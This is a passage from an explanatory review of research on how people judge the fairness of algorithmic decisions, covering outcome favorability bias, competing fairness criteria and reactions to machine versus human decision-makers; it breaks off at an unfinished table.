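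The idea that people overestimate what they deserve fits Cui and Yasseri's finding about participants who missed an award they thought they had earned. It fits the German allocation experiment less easily, because nobody there earned a garden plot by working for it, although a participant could still have thought her circumstances gave her the better claim. Overestimating what they deserve also directly explains only why people judge the result unfair. To explain why they rate the procedure as less fair too, we have to assume that they infer a bad procedure from an undeserved result, or that they have some reason to want the procedure to be at fault.

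### Blaming the system

One reason is self-protection. People tend to credit successes to themselves and blame failures on something else, a pattern psychologists call self-serving attribution. In an early experiment, published in 1964, Johnson, Feigenbaum and Weiby had education students teach arithmetic to two pupils they could not see. The students tended to credit their own teaching when a pupil who had started badly improved, and to blame the pupil when he continued to do badly.

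If a careful and impartial system rejects an applicant, the most likely explanation is something about the applicant. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations* that people use the fairness of a procedure to judge whether an outcome reflects on them, so good and bad outcomes affect their opinion of themselves more when the procedure is fair. This gives people a motive to call a procedure unfair after they fail and fair after they pass, because passing a fair test means more.

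Self-protection can hardly be the main cause of the effect in both Germany and on Mechanical Turk. If it were, the effect would be large when a decision judges a person's merit and small when it doesn't. The Masters qualification judges a worker's performance, whereas missing out on a preferred garden plot or kindergarten place doesn't reflect anyone's ability. Yet relative to the scale, the outcome changed procedural ratings in Germany at least as much as failing changed ratings on Mechanical Turk, though the comparison is rough.

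Self-serving attribution may sometimes be a reasonable inference. Dale Miller and Michael Ross argued in 1975 that people mostly expect to succeed, and that they can reasonably explain expected results by their own efforts and unexpected ones by outside causes. A teacher who has taught many pupils successfully has some reason to suspect that the problem lies with a pupil who fails.

### Judging an unseen procedure by its result

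Fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologists Kees van den Bos and Allan Lind developed, holds that people who depend on an authority use its fairness to judge whether they can trust it. They rarely have all the information they need to judge that fairness, so they substitute what they do know. Someone who does not know what others received may judge the fairness of her own outcome by the procedure. This is one explanation for the fair process effect, people's greater willingness to accept a bad outcome from a fair procedure. Someone who knows the outcome but not the procedure may judge the fairness of the procedure by the outcome.

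In a 1999 paper, Van den Bos tested when outcomes influence how people judge a procedure. He compared participants who could voice their opinion before a decision, participants who were told they could not, and participants who were told nothing about it. The outcome influenced judgments of the procedure most in the group that was told nothing. Applicants assessed by a bank's scoring system are usually not told whether they can voice an opinion either.

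In this mechanism, people use the outcome to fill a gap in their knowledge of the procedure, without self-interest or vanity. The outcome favorability bias is usually described differently. Esch and colleagues, in their study of course topics, describe a positive result as overriding people's evaluation of the procedure, which implies that people had formed one. If people are only filling a gap, information about the procedure should shrink the effect of the outcome.

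So far, information about the algorithm has not clearly weakened the effect of outcomes on perceived fairness. In the German allocation experiment, even a technical explanation left the effect unchanged. On Mechanical Turk, failing lowered ratings by 0.11 points less when the organization published details of its algorithm, with a 95% interval from 0.55 less to 0.33 more. These tests are weak because the workers read only that the organization published such details, and a diagram of a neural network doesn't tell most people whether the network treats them fairly. Van den Bos's participants learned whether anyone would listen to them, which they could judge at once.

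### Whether the effect is a bias at all

A rejection can be evidence that a system is faulty. When an applicant has good reason to think she qualifies, lowering her opinion of a system that rejects her may be an ordinary inference, like a teacher's doubts about an exam that her best student failed.

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any experiment. A sound system approves 90% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people. A faulty one approves half of all applicants at random. An applicant considers the two equally likely beforehand, and she is qualified with probability q, as far as she knows. A sound system would reject her with probability 0.1q + 0.8(1 − q), and a faulty one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, after a rejection she should put the chance that the system is sound at

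(0.8 − 0.7q) / (0.8 − 0.7q + 0.5)

| | 80% sure of being qualified | 20% sure of being qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sound system rejects her | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Chance that a faulty system rejects her | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the system is sound, after a rejection | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Chance that the system is sound, after an approval | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An applicant who expects to pass should lower her opinion of the system after a rejection and raise it after an approval, which is the pattern researchers call a bias. About three quarters of the Mechanical Turk workers expected to pass, so average ratings should be higher after favorable results than after unfavorable ones. Participants in the German experiment also had more reason for their ratings than the randomization suggests, because they didn't know the results were random, and getting the option they preferred was some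 evidence that the system took their preferences into account.

But by the same inference, a rejection should also make the confident applicant less sure of herself, lowering her estimate of the chance that she is qualified from 80% to 65%. If she decides that the system is probably faulty but remains 80% sure of herself, she has accepted only the convenient part of the conclusion. The initial 80% may also be too high. If an honest look at her record would make her only 40% sure, she should put the chance that the system is sound at 51% after the rejection, not 32%. Her reasoning about the system would then be correct, but biased by her overestimate of how qualified she is.

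How much a rejection should lower an applicant's trust in the system also depends on what else she knows. If she has read a thorough audit and is 95% sure that the system is sound, a rejection should lower that figure only to 90%, even if she is 80% sure that she is qualified. Half of the Mechanical Turk workers saw similar evidence, a table with an error rate of about 6.4% for every group. Suppose a worker believed the table, assumed the rate was the same for people who deserved to pass and people who didn't, and was 80% sure that she deserved to pass. After failing, she should have put the chance that the algorithm was wrong about her at only 21%, so she would have had little reason to rate the system a whole point lower. Workers who doubted the table had more reason to do so, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many doubted it.

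### The workers who expected to fail

In the illustration, anyone less than 43% sure of being qualified should expect a rejection and think better of the system after getting one. But the Mechanical Turk workers who expected to fail thought worse of it, though this result comes from only 153 people and has a p-value of 0.02. If their ratings varied about as much as everyone else's, the drop was roughly half a point, and the drop among workers who expected to pass must have been about 1.2 points to produce the overall average. The inference predicts a larger drop among confident workers, but any drop among those who expected to fail needs another explanation.

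Wang and colleagues suggest that people who expect an unfavorable result may have less faith in algorithms in general. This would explain why workers who expected one gave lower ratings overall, but not why their ratings also depended on whether they passed, since those with less faith in algorithms were as likely to pass as to fail.

Workers said whether they expected to pass, not whether they thought they deserved to, and this distinction suggests a better explanation. The woman over 54 who expected to fail because of her age and sex did not have a low opinion of her work. Suppose a worker like her is 80% sure that she deserves to pass, but also 80% sure that the algorithm is biased and would fail 90% of people like her. Her chance of failing, given these beliefs, is about 77%. If she does fail, her confidence that the algorithm is sound should drop from 20% to about 6%, whereas a pass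 would raise it to about 66%. Her suspicion of bias would then explain both her expectation of failing and her low fairness rating, and neither would be irrational.

Workers may also have had a different kind of fault in mind from the one in the illustration, which assumes that a faulty system approves half of the applicants. If a faulty system approved only 10% at random, a rejection would make every applicant less confident that the system is sound. Even an applicant who was only 20% sure of being qualified would lower their estimate that it is sound from 50% to 42%. Mechanical Turk workers who knew that Amazon does not disclose how it awards the qualification could easily have suspected that the algorithm was too strict.

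The remaining explanations are less flattering. Some workers may have hoped to pass but said they expected to fail, to prepare themselves for bad news. Others may have agreed that they fell short of the algorithm's standard but preferred another standard, as the less hardworking respondents did in Messick and Sentis's questionnaire. Disappointed people may also give lower ratings to anything they are asked to rate. The lawsuit experiments show that self-interest distorts judgments of fairness even before there is an outcome to learn from, so inference probably does not explain the whole effect. To measure how much it explains, researchers would have to ask people before the decision whether they deserve to pass and, separately, whether they expect to. Inference could not explain why someone who said she did not deserve to pass, and expected to fail, still called the system unfair after failing.

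## How people interpret evidence of group bias

Mechanical Turk workers who saw a table of unequal error rates lowered their fairness ratings much less than workers who failed. Self-interest is one explanation, but how people interpret the table may be another. Measured fairness can affect how people rate a system only if they notice the figures, understand them and accept the criterion behind them. Even people with no stake in a decision may not do all three, so perceived and measured fairness could diverge even without an outcome favorability bias.

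### Reading the error rates

In the first of two experiments by Utz, 594 people imagined applying for a large loan and saw what share of each group had mistakenly been given a loan they could not repay. In one version, the rates were 8.4% for women and 8.3% for men. In another, they were 6.2% for women and 10.8% for men, and in a third, 6.2% for single people and 10.8% for married people. Among participants who saw the near-equal rates, only 30% recognized them as such, while 29% thought the algorithm favored men and 24% thought it favored women. The share who answered correctly was 47% when the rates favored men and 33% when they favored married people.

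The measure was easy to misread. A higher rate means that the bank was more lenient, but a participant could reasonably think that a loan doesn't help someone who can't repay it. The table also gave near-equal rates for three age groups, which may have drawn attention away from the gap. For the second experiment, with 394 men and women, Utz left out the age groups, widened the gap to 4.2% for women and 12.8% for men, and worded the question more clearly. This time 77% saw that the algorithm favored men, and 59% of those shown near-equal rates recognized them as such. Because Utz made these changes together, we can't tell which helped most.

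Participants then rated the statement "This algorithm disadvantages certain groups" from 1 to 7:

| | Near-equal rates | Rates favoring men |
|---|---|---|
| Men, first experiment | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Women, first experiment | 5.00 | 5.06 |
| Men, second experiment | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| Women, second experiment | 4.65 | 5.28 |

Contrary to Utz's prediction of self-interest, men and women disagreed only about the unbiased algorithm. In the first experiment, women considered the biased and unbiased algorithms almost equally discriminatory. In the second, women distinguished between them, and the difference between men's and women's reactions was statistically significant only among participants who understood the rates.

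Utz suggests that women face more discrimination in daily life and expect it from algorithms too. This expectation could be rational, because the table covered only one kind of mistake. A bank can give bad loans to men and women at the same rate and still turn away far more women who would have repaid. Women rated the algorithm favoring married people as the most discriminatory of all (5.47, against 4.90 among men). Self-interest does not explain this, since participants' own marital status had no reliable effect on their ratings.

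Better understanding seems to make people more sensitive to bias. In the second experiment, unequal rates raised the discrimination rating by 0.84 points among all participants and by 1.43 points among those who read the rates correctly. The larger figure probably exaggerates the effect of understanding, because Utz checked comprehension after the ratings, and participants who distrusted the near-equal algorithm would have been more likely to give the wrong answer. Even a clear gap in the rates had little effect on whether people thought an algorithm should make loan decisions. That rating fell from 3.59 to 3.37 on a 7-point scale, which could be due to chance.

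People also struggle to understand fairness rules written in plain words. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) described a rule that a hiring manager had to follow and asked nine questions about it, such as whether it always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In their first survey, 147 Americans read about demographic parity and answered an average of 6.2 questions correctly. Seven of the questions had only two answers to choose from, so someone guessing would have got about four right. Participants who said they had applied only the rule averaged 7.1, but those who admitted using their own ideas of a correct decision averaged 4.9. Some wrong answers may therefore have come from people who understood the rule but preferred another.

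A second survey of 349 people added equalized odds, which equalizes both error rates across groups, and equal opportunity, which equalizes only one. More educated participants understood the rules better. Participants had the most trouble understanding the version of equal opportunity that equalizes false negatives, the share of qualified applicants who get no offer. Participants who understood a rule poorly tended to be less negative about it, so some of the apparent public support for a rule may come from people who don't know what it requires.

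### Which criterion people prefer

Between 2018 and 2020, several research groups tried to settle the conflict between criteria by asking the public, and got different answers.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers to judge algorithms that predict crime and another 100 to judge algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each worker compared up to 20 pairs of equally accurate algorithms. For each pair, the worker saw ten people's race and sex, their actual outcomes, and both algorithms' predictions, then chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory.

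The researchers considered four criteria: demographic parity, equal overall accuracy, equal precision and equal false negative rates. They initially gave each a 25% chance of being the worker's criterion, and assumed that a worker would usually pick the algorithm that violated that criterion more. After each answer, a program updated the four probabilities by Bayes' rule and selected the next comparison to best distinguish the criteria. In simulations, presenting comparisons in random order took at least 600 steps to reach a similar result.

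For 80% of workers in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, the program assigned a probability above 80% that they followed demographic parity. No other criterion matched more than 4% of workers. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that workers would follow equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

But demographic parity is also the only one of the four criteria that ignores actual outcomes, so a worker who looked only at the predictions, perhaps to save effort, would have seemed to support it. One worker whose answers fit demographic parity explained a choice by writing, "It expected only black females to reoffend." To make the other criteria easier to apply, Srivastava and colleagues calculated all four measures for another group of workers. Demographic parity still matched the answers of 17 of 20 workers for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

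In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion by asking 502 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two flawed algorithms for deciding which defendants get bail. For example, one algorithm might wrongly refuse bail to 35% of both Black and white defendants who would have appeared for trial, but be 79% accurate for one race and 53% for the other. The second was 61% accurate for both races, but its rates of wrongful refusal were 45% for one and 24% for the other. Other workers compared algorithms that differed in the share of defendants granted bail or in whether they used race.

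Workers preferred equal rates of wrongful bail refusal to equal accuracy, by 54% to 15% when the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants and by 57% to 18% when they disadvantaged Black defendants. The rest were unsure. Workers also preferred equal rates of wrongful refusal to equal bail rates (demographic parity) by 47% to 16% when white defendants were worse off, but had no clear preference when Black defendants were worse off. In the nine comparisons without a clear preference, at least 24% of workers favored each side.

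Harrison and colleagues suspect that their result differs from Srivastava and colleagues' because the two teams displayed the algorithms differently. This is plausible, since their bail study showed the rate of wrongful refusals in a labeled bar chart, whereas most of Srivastava's workers had to work out error rates from pictures of ten people. The wording of the questions may matter too, because people may find a system unfair without calling it discriminatory. In the bail study, 39% of workers rated at least one system as both mostly unbiased and mostly unfair. One of them objected that wrongly refusing bail to 35% of defendants was a high error rate, even if it was the same for both races. But wording can't explain the whole disagreement, because the only system that workers clearly tended to call biased had equal bail rates and wrongly refused bail to more Black defendants.

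The preferred criterion may change again when people compare two individuals. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 people how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, a proportional division gives the applicants about $31,800 and $18,200.

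Participants rated the proportional division as fairer than an equal one for every pair of rates, and fairer than giving everything to the better applicant except when the rates were very far apart. This may reflect a belief in rewarding merit, but the proportional division was also the compromise between the other two options. Most banks couldn't use it because they approve or reject each application instead of sharing one sum between two people.

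A second survey of 1,800 people added the applicants' race. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the applicant with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that applicant was Black. Harrison and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in perceived fairness based on which race a system disadvantaged, although some of the differences were large. For example, 81% of workers thought a system that ignored race was fair when it granted bail to more Black defendants, compared with 51% when it granted bail to more white defendants. With only about 40 people in each group and many comparisons to correct for, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

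### When a gap seems justified

These early studies mostly gave people no information about why groups differed. Researchers have since studied whether people accept a gap in error rates if the groups were different to begin with. Error rates are averages over everyone on one side of a cutoff, including people far from it, so they can differ between groups even if the cutoff is the same for everyone. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

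Suppose a bank knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and approves anyone with a chance of at least 50%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 people, each 90% likely to repay | 25 people, each 60% likely to repay |
| Rejected | 50 people, each 30% likely to repay | 75 people, each 20% likely to repay |
| Expected number who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Share of qualified applicants approved | 75% | 50% |

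The bank applies one standard to everyone, yet it approves 75% of the qualified applicants in group A and only 50% in group B. Closing this gap by approving more people in group B would mean lending to about 38 people who are 20% likely to repay, while still rejecting people in group A who are 30% likely to. An auditor who uses equalized odds would object to the original policy, and a rejected applicant from group A might object to the correction. The example assumes that the bank's estimates are right. If poor data makes them too low for group B, the gap is at least partly due to the bank's error.

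*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung et al., 2026) tested how people respond to such differences. Its 85 participants read about software that detects cancer in patients from "Race A" and "Race B". Across 28 questions, the researchers varied the accuracy of models trained on each race alone and the amount of training data from each race. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems. For example, if the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, the first system was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

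Participants preferred equal accuracy in the combined system when the separate models were equally accurate, and also when they had no information about the separate models. But when the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the gap. They rated it clearly above the system that equalized accuracy at the average, and usually above the one that raised accuracy for both races to the higher level, though the evidence for the second difference was weaker.

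Participants' judgments also depended on how much training data each race had. If the race with less data had the more accurate model, participants tended to favor keeping the gap, perhaps because they concluded that cancer was harder to detect in the other race. If the race with more data had the more accurate model, participants rated no system significantly fairer than the others. A developer can correct a lack of data, which may make the gap harder to accept.

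The preference for keeping the gap is odd, because the first system was better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tolerating a gap made more sense in the choice Srivastava and colleagues had offered, between a cancer algorithm that was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men and one that was 86% accurate for both. Both sexes did better with the unequal algorithm. Tong and colleagues think that their participants used the separate models as a reference point and judged any departure from it. Participants may also have doubted that a combined system could be 88% accurate for Race B when a model dedicated to that race was only 78% accurate.

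The result needs replication with other participants. Tong and colleagues collected their data in late 2023 and early 2024, mostly from people with some knowledge of machine learning. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as rushing or answering repeated questions inconsistently. Their statistical tests also treated ratings as independent, even though each participant rated every system. Still, the study may explain why earlier surveys disagreed. People may want equal results by default but accept a difference once they believe they know a legitimate reason for it.

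### What information an algorithm should use

All these criteria concern results, but a person might accept the results and still object to the information used to produce them. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied which facts about a defendant people think an algorithm may fairly use to predict reoffending. According to Harrison and colleagues, the team found that people's answers depend on whether they consider a fact relevant, reliable and within the defendant's control. About a fifth of participants thought it fair to use race, but 42% did if it made the predictions more accurate. Course slides from MPI-SWS, a German research institute for software systems, add privacy and causal relationships to the properties that matter. They also propose measuring each feature's perceived fairness as the fraction of people who consider its use fair.

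People disagree about these facts partly because their views and experiences differ. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience with bail decisions influence which features people think an algorithm may fairly use.

Those surveys asked people to judge decisions about others. *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (Estornell, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people who believed that an algorithm had just made a decision about them. The researchers told 1,404 Mechanical Turk workers that an algorithm would choose who got extra paid work labeling pictures of dogs, but actually hired at random. One supposed algorithm used only the worker's performance on a test. Another added eyesight and age, which people can't control but which most people in a pilot survey had considered relevant. A third used all of these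 plus the income and occupation of the worker's parents, which seem irrelevant but supposedly made the algorithm more accurate.

Workers who got the job rated all three algorithms about the same. Among workers who were turned down and had seen the accuracy figures, those assessed on eyesight and age, whether or not their parents' background was also used, were more satisfied and more likely to think the decision justified than those assessed on performance alone. A feature's relevance therefore seems to matter more than whether people can control it. In the pilot survey, control had no detectable effect on how fair people thought it was to use a feature.

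Rejected workers showed some discomfort with the use of parental information when they were given money to share. At the end, each worker could share a $1 bonus with the person who had supposedly recommended the algorithm. Among rejected workers who had not seen accuracy figures, fewer shared anything when the algorithm used their parents' background. A separate group of 114 people, who chose between algorithms as a manager would, showed no such discomfort and judged the most accurate algorithm to be the fairest.

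Workers with poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower on a five-point scale for fairness, justification and satisfaction, a larger difference than the one between hired and rejected workers. Age and parents' income made no such difference. Estornell and colleagues could randomize hiring but not eyesight, so workers with poor eyesight may have differed in other ways, and the stakes were small. Still, the result suggests that outcome favorability is not always the strongest influence.

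### Fair divisions and individual circumstances

A person can accept a fairness criterion in general and still think it misses something about her own case. In 2017, for example, Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal compared group discussions with algorithms that divide things such as rent. Some recipients judged the algorithms' results unfair, even though the algorithms had mathematical proofs of fairness.

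To see what such a proof covers, suppose Ana and Ben share an apartment that costs $2,000 a month. Ana says the large room is worth $1,200 to her and the small one $800. Ben says they are worth $1,100 and $900 to him. An algorithm gives Ana the large room at a price of p and Ben the small room at 2,000 − p. The division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's room at the other's price:

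Ana: 1,200 − p ≥ 800 − (2,000 − p), so p ≤ 1,200

Ben: 900 − (2,000 − p) ≥ 1,100 − p, so p ≥ 1,100

At a price of $1,150, each gets a room for $50 less than they said it was worth. But Ben might earn half as much as Ana, or might have given up the large room last year as a favor. He might also have struggled to put a dollar value on a room and entered the wrong amount. The proof would still hold, because it depends only on the numbers they entered and assumes that each cares only about their own room and rent.

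Lee and Baykal's participants objected for similar reasons. The algorithms ignored other ideas of fairness and people's concern for one another, and participants made mistakes when they turned their preferences into numbers. Ben could have mentioned his income in a discussion. Hosseini (2023) argues in *The Fairness Fair* that research on fair division should consider how people perceive outcomes, and that its solutions should be verifiable.

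People raise many considerations about fairness when researchers don't give them a list to choose from. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, Szafran and Bach (2024) analyzed 3,697 answers in which German survey participants explained why they thought an automated decision was fair or unfair. They sorted the reasons into 23 categories covering the human side of decisions, shortcomings of the data, effects on society and properties of the technology. An audit of error rates addresses only a few of these concerns.

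### Whether teaching changes these judgments

If people reject a criterion because they misunderstand it, teaching could bring perceived fairness closer to measured fairness. In 2017, Emma Pierson surveyed computer science students before and after classes on algorithmic fairness and found that their views changed. The students may partly have repeated what they had just heard, and their answers don't show how they would react to a decision about themselves.

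Later studies give little reason to expect that teaching people about fairness criteria will increase support for any particular one. In the hiring surveys by Saha and colleagues, participants who understood a rule better tended to be more critical of it. Tong and colleagues' participants knew more about machine learning than most people, yet they often preferred unequal accuracy to the parity that common fairness measures require. Both results are consistent with some people rejecting a criterion because they understand it, but neither study randomly assigned people to learn anything, so education or interest in the subject could also explain them.

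It is also unclear whose judgment should count if teaching does change people's minds. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes surveys that use public preferences as a standard for mathematical criteria, because they assume that people are good judges of what is fair. If a lesson changes people's answers, a researcher who prefers the later ones needs a reason beyond what people think. Teaching people to read an error rate correctly is easier to defend, because there is a right answer. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to such a lesson before telling them that an algorithm had approved or rejected them. This would show whether people who understand the evidence of bias still give more weight to their own result.

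## Whether it matters that a machine decides

The woman in the loan example might have thought her rejection fairer if a loan officer, rather than the bank's scoring system, had rejected her for the same reasons. To test this, researchers describe the same decision to all participants, but tell some that a person made it and others that a machine did. People consider the machine less fair in some of these experiments, but in others they consider it fairer, at least when the decision goes against them.

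### The same mistakes by an analyst and a model

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Mechanical Turk workers ten loan applicants, five men and five women. For each applicant, workers saw a prediction of whether the person would repay and then learned what happened. About half the workers read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the others read that a statistical model had. In both groups, six of the ten predictions were right.

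The researchers also varied which applicants the four mistakes affected. In the unbiased version, the predictor wrongly predicted that two men and two women would default. In the biased version, it wrongly predicted default for all four women who repaid and made no mistakes about men. Among these ten applicants, the unbiased version satisfies equalized odds exactly, and the biased version does not.

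By the end of the experiment, workers rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought the model was less accurate and harder to understand, although they had seen the same information about both. The ratings didn't differ detectably until the first mistake, after which the model's fell further. A biased analyst ended up with about the same ratings as an unbiased model. With about 45 workers in each group, there could have been a moderate difference between those two that wasn't detected, but the analyst label clearly offset much of the effect of a very large bias.

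Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish a model more than an analyst for biased mistakes. After a first biased mistake, the model's fairness rating fell 0.43 standard deviations further than the analyst's. After an unbiased mistake, the gaps ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant on any question. But separate tests of the biased and unbiased versions don't establish that bias widened the gap.

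Workers' comments followed the same pattern. Of the comments the researchers could classify, 25% of those about the analyst contained praise, compared with 6% of those about the model. Two workers who saw the biased analyst still called the analyst fair.

### Why removing human bias can seem unfair

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, offer an explanation for such results. An algorithm may remove a manager's prejudices, but people think that reducing them to a number leaves out qualities that are hard to measure, and therefore the context needed to interpret the qualities it does measure. Newman and colleagues cite engineers at Google, who rejected an algorithm for hiring and promotion decisions even though management could show that it was as accurate as people and more efficient.

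In their first experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its workforce. Participants rated the decision's fairness at 4.21 on a 7-point scale when an algorithm chose the employees and 4.92 when managers did, a difference of half a standard deviation. They thought the algorithm and the managers gave similar weight to numbers such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less weight to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43). They also believed the algorithm considered more factors, about 7.5 compared with 6.0, so they weren't objecting to a lack of information as such.

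The difference in perceived attention to personal qualities statistically accounted for part of the difference in fairness ratings. But the workers answered both sets of questions in one survey, so some may have disliked the algorithm first and found a reason afterwards.

In a larger experiment, Newman and colleagues asked 1,654 employees of a private university about a new process for deciding on promotions, layoffs and pay, and varied who ran it and what it considered. Employees rated an algorithm at 3.35 and a human team at 3.52, a difference of only 0.11 standard deviations. They gave 3.30 to a process that considered numbers such as project completion rates, and 3.58 to one that considered qualities such as leadership. What the process considered mattered slightly more than who ran it, but employees still preferred the human team when the algorithm supposedly considered personal qualities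 too.

People may doubt that an algorithm can use such information even if it has it. In another of the experiments, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. Telling them what the evaluation would cover, such as the quality of their ideas and their tone of voice, raised fairness ratings when the evaluator was human but not when it was an algorithm.

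Most studies of personnel decisions have similar results. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*. On average, people rated algorithmic decisions lower on fairness and trust, and found organizations that used them less attractive to work for. The size of these reactions depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. However, an average can hide opposite reactions to good and bad news, and participants in the experiments described so far had received neither.

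### Losing to a manager and losing to a machine

In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) ran six experiments with 2,794 participants on decisions about the participants themselves. In the first, 177 students at an Asian university imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and an offer to return to the company. In the second, 421 Americans imagined a similar dispute over a bonus. Either a human resources manager with ten years of experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Participants then rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was on a 7-point scale.

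Participants who lost rated the AI higher than the manager, by 0.72 points in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.22) and 0.53 points in the second (0.13 to 0.93). Those who won rated the AI slightly lower, by 0.23 and 0.31 points, but both of these differences could be due to chance. The same results show how much losing lowered the rating of each decision-maker:

| Drop in rating after losing | Manager | AI system |
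|---|---|---|
| Dispute between interns | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| Dispute over a bonus | 2.35 | 1.51 |

The effect of the outcome was about half as large for the AI as for the manager in the first experiment and about a third smaller in the second. Miazek and Bocian (2025) also found, in three experiments with 1,880 Americans, that self-interest biased people's judgments of AI less than their judgments of humans. They attribute this to people liking AI less and seeing it as having less of a mind.

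Choi and Chao explain their result differently. They argue that people who win have no reason to examine the decision-maker, while people who lose do examine it and find that an AI has no emotions to distort its judgment. But the pattern would also appear if everyone thought equally hard and drew a reasonable inference. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 30% chance that a manager is prejudiced against her and would certainly decide for her colleague, and only a 10% chance that an AI is. An impartial decision-maker would choose either of them with equal probability. If p is the chance of prejudice before the decision, the chance after she loses is

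p / (p + (1 − p)/2)

If she loses, the probability she assigns to a grudge would be 46% for the manager and 18% for the AI, compared with zero for both if she wins. The experiments also found a difference between the two decision-makers only after a loss. On this account, people accept bad news more easily from an AI because they have less reason to suspect it of holding a grudge.

The AI's advantage did not extend to all bad news. In two experiments, participants imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift. They accepted dismissal more readily from an AI than from a manager because they thought the AI was fairer, but they did not accept a three-month suspension more readily from an AI. They may have thought the suspension was reasonable and so had no reason to be suspicious of whoever imposed it.

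In another experiment, 218 students clicked on dots in a computer task. Either an AI or a research assistant supposedly judged their practice round, and all of them had to do five more. The students thought the AI was less emotional, and therefore fairer, than the assistant. Those who gave higher fairness ratings performed better in the final round. Choi and Chao see this as evidence that fairness made the students try harder. But the students gave their ratings after the final round, so doing well may have improved their opinion of the decision-maker.

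### Reminding people that AI can be biased

If people trust an AI because they assume it is impartial, a reminder that it can copy human prejudice should weaken that trust. In Choi and Chao's last experiment, all 1,092 participants imagined missing out on a bonus. Some of those in the AI condition also read that algorithms can learn biases from managers' past decisions. In an article for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) report that people who read this reacted to the AI the same way as to a human.

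The data are less clear. The published coefficients compare each group with the average of all three groups, not with the group that had a human manager. The differences between groups, calculated from these coefficients, give the AI an advantage over the manager of about 0.29 points without the reminder and about 0.16 points with it. The estimated advantage was therefore a little over half as large with the reminder, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that the reminder had any effect or that any advantage remained. Choi and Chao acknowledge that people may place an AI with known biases somewhere between a manager and an ordinary AI.

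Even without the reminder, the AI's advantage was smaller than in the earlier experiments, where it was 0.72 and 0.53 points. The AI in those experiments had ten years of personnel data, which may explain part of its advantage. In this experiment, both decision-makers relied on the same company manuals.

Chao and Choi are more concerned that employees will resign themselves to unfair AI decisions than that they will rebel against AI. Their experiments can't show how often this happens, because participants had no independent way to tell whether the decision was right. But the result suggests that a company whose system wrongly denies people bonuses could receive fewer complaints than one whose managers make the same mistakes.

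### Acceptance by a person

In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) report ten studies of decisions such as whether to accept a customer's application. People reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted them than when a person did. The difference was smaller after a rejection. Managers had expected otherwise, and worried about how customers would react to rejections by an algorithm.

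The researchers explain this by self-serving attribution. Customers find it easier to credit an acceptance to their own merits when a person made the decision, but they can blame a rejection on either a person or an algorithm. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms*, co-author Stefano Puntoni points out that the opposite would also make sense, because if people consider algorithms more objective, an algorithm's approval should be the greater compliment.

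One of the studies suggests that people miss something social when a machine decides. Participants applied to a country club and were all accepted. They felt better about the club when a person named Sam had reviewed the application than when a robot had. But an algorithm with the name Sam and a cartoon of a human face did about as well as the real person. The cartoon may make the algorithm's approval feel more personal, though it doesn't make the algorithm a better judge of merit. An earlier conference poster by Choi and Chao (2021), *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, supports this interpretation. They found that people responded better to an AI than to a human after bad news because the AI seemed fairer, and worse after good news because it seemed less sociable.

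The two sets of experiments therefore conflict less than they first seem to. In both, reactions to good and bad news differ less when a machine decides than when a person does. In Choi and Chao's experiments, this is mainly because people react less negatively to bad news from a machine, and in Yalcin and colleagues' experiments because they react less positively to good news from one.

Choi and Chao suggest that this depends on whether people stand to gain or lose. The customers wanted something new from a company, while the employees already had a position to protect. This explanation fits the experiments on dismissal, but it fits those on a bonus or an offer to return less clearly, because participants could also see these as gains. To test the idea, researchers would have to present the same outcome as a gain to some people and as the avoidance of a loss to others.

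### Which differences explain the conflict

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Whose outcome | What participants rated | Rating of the machine compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
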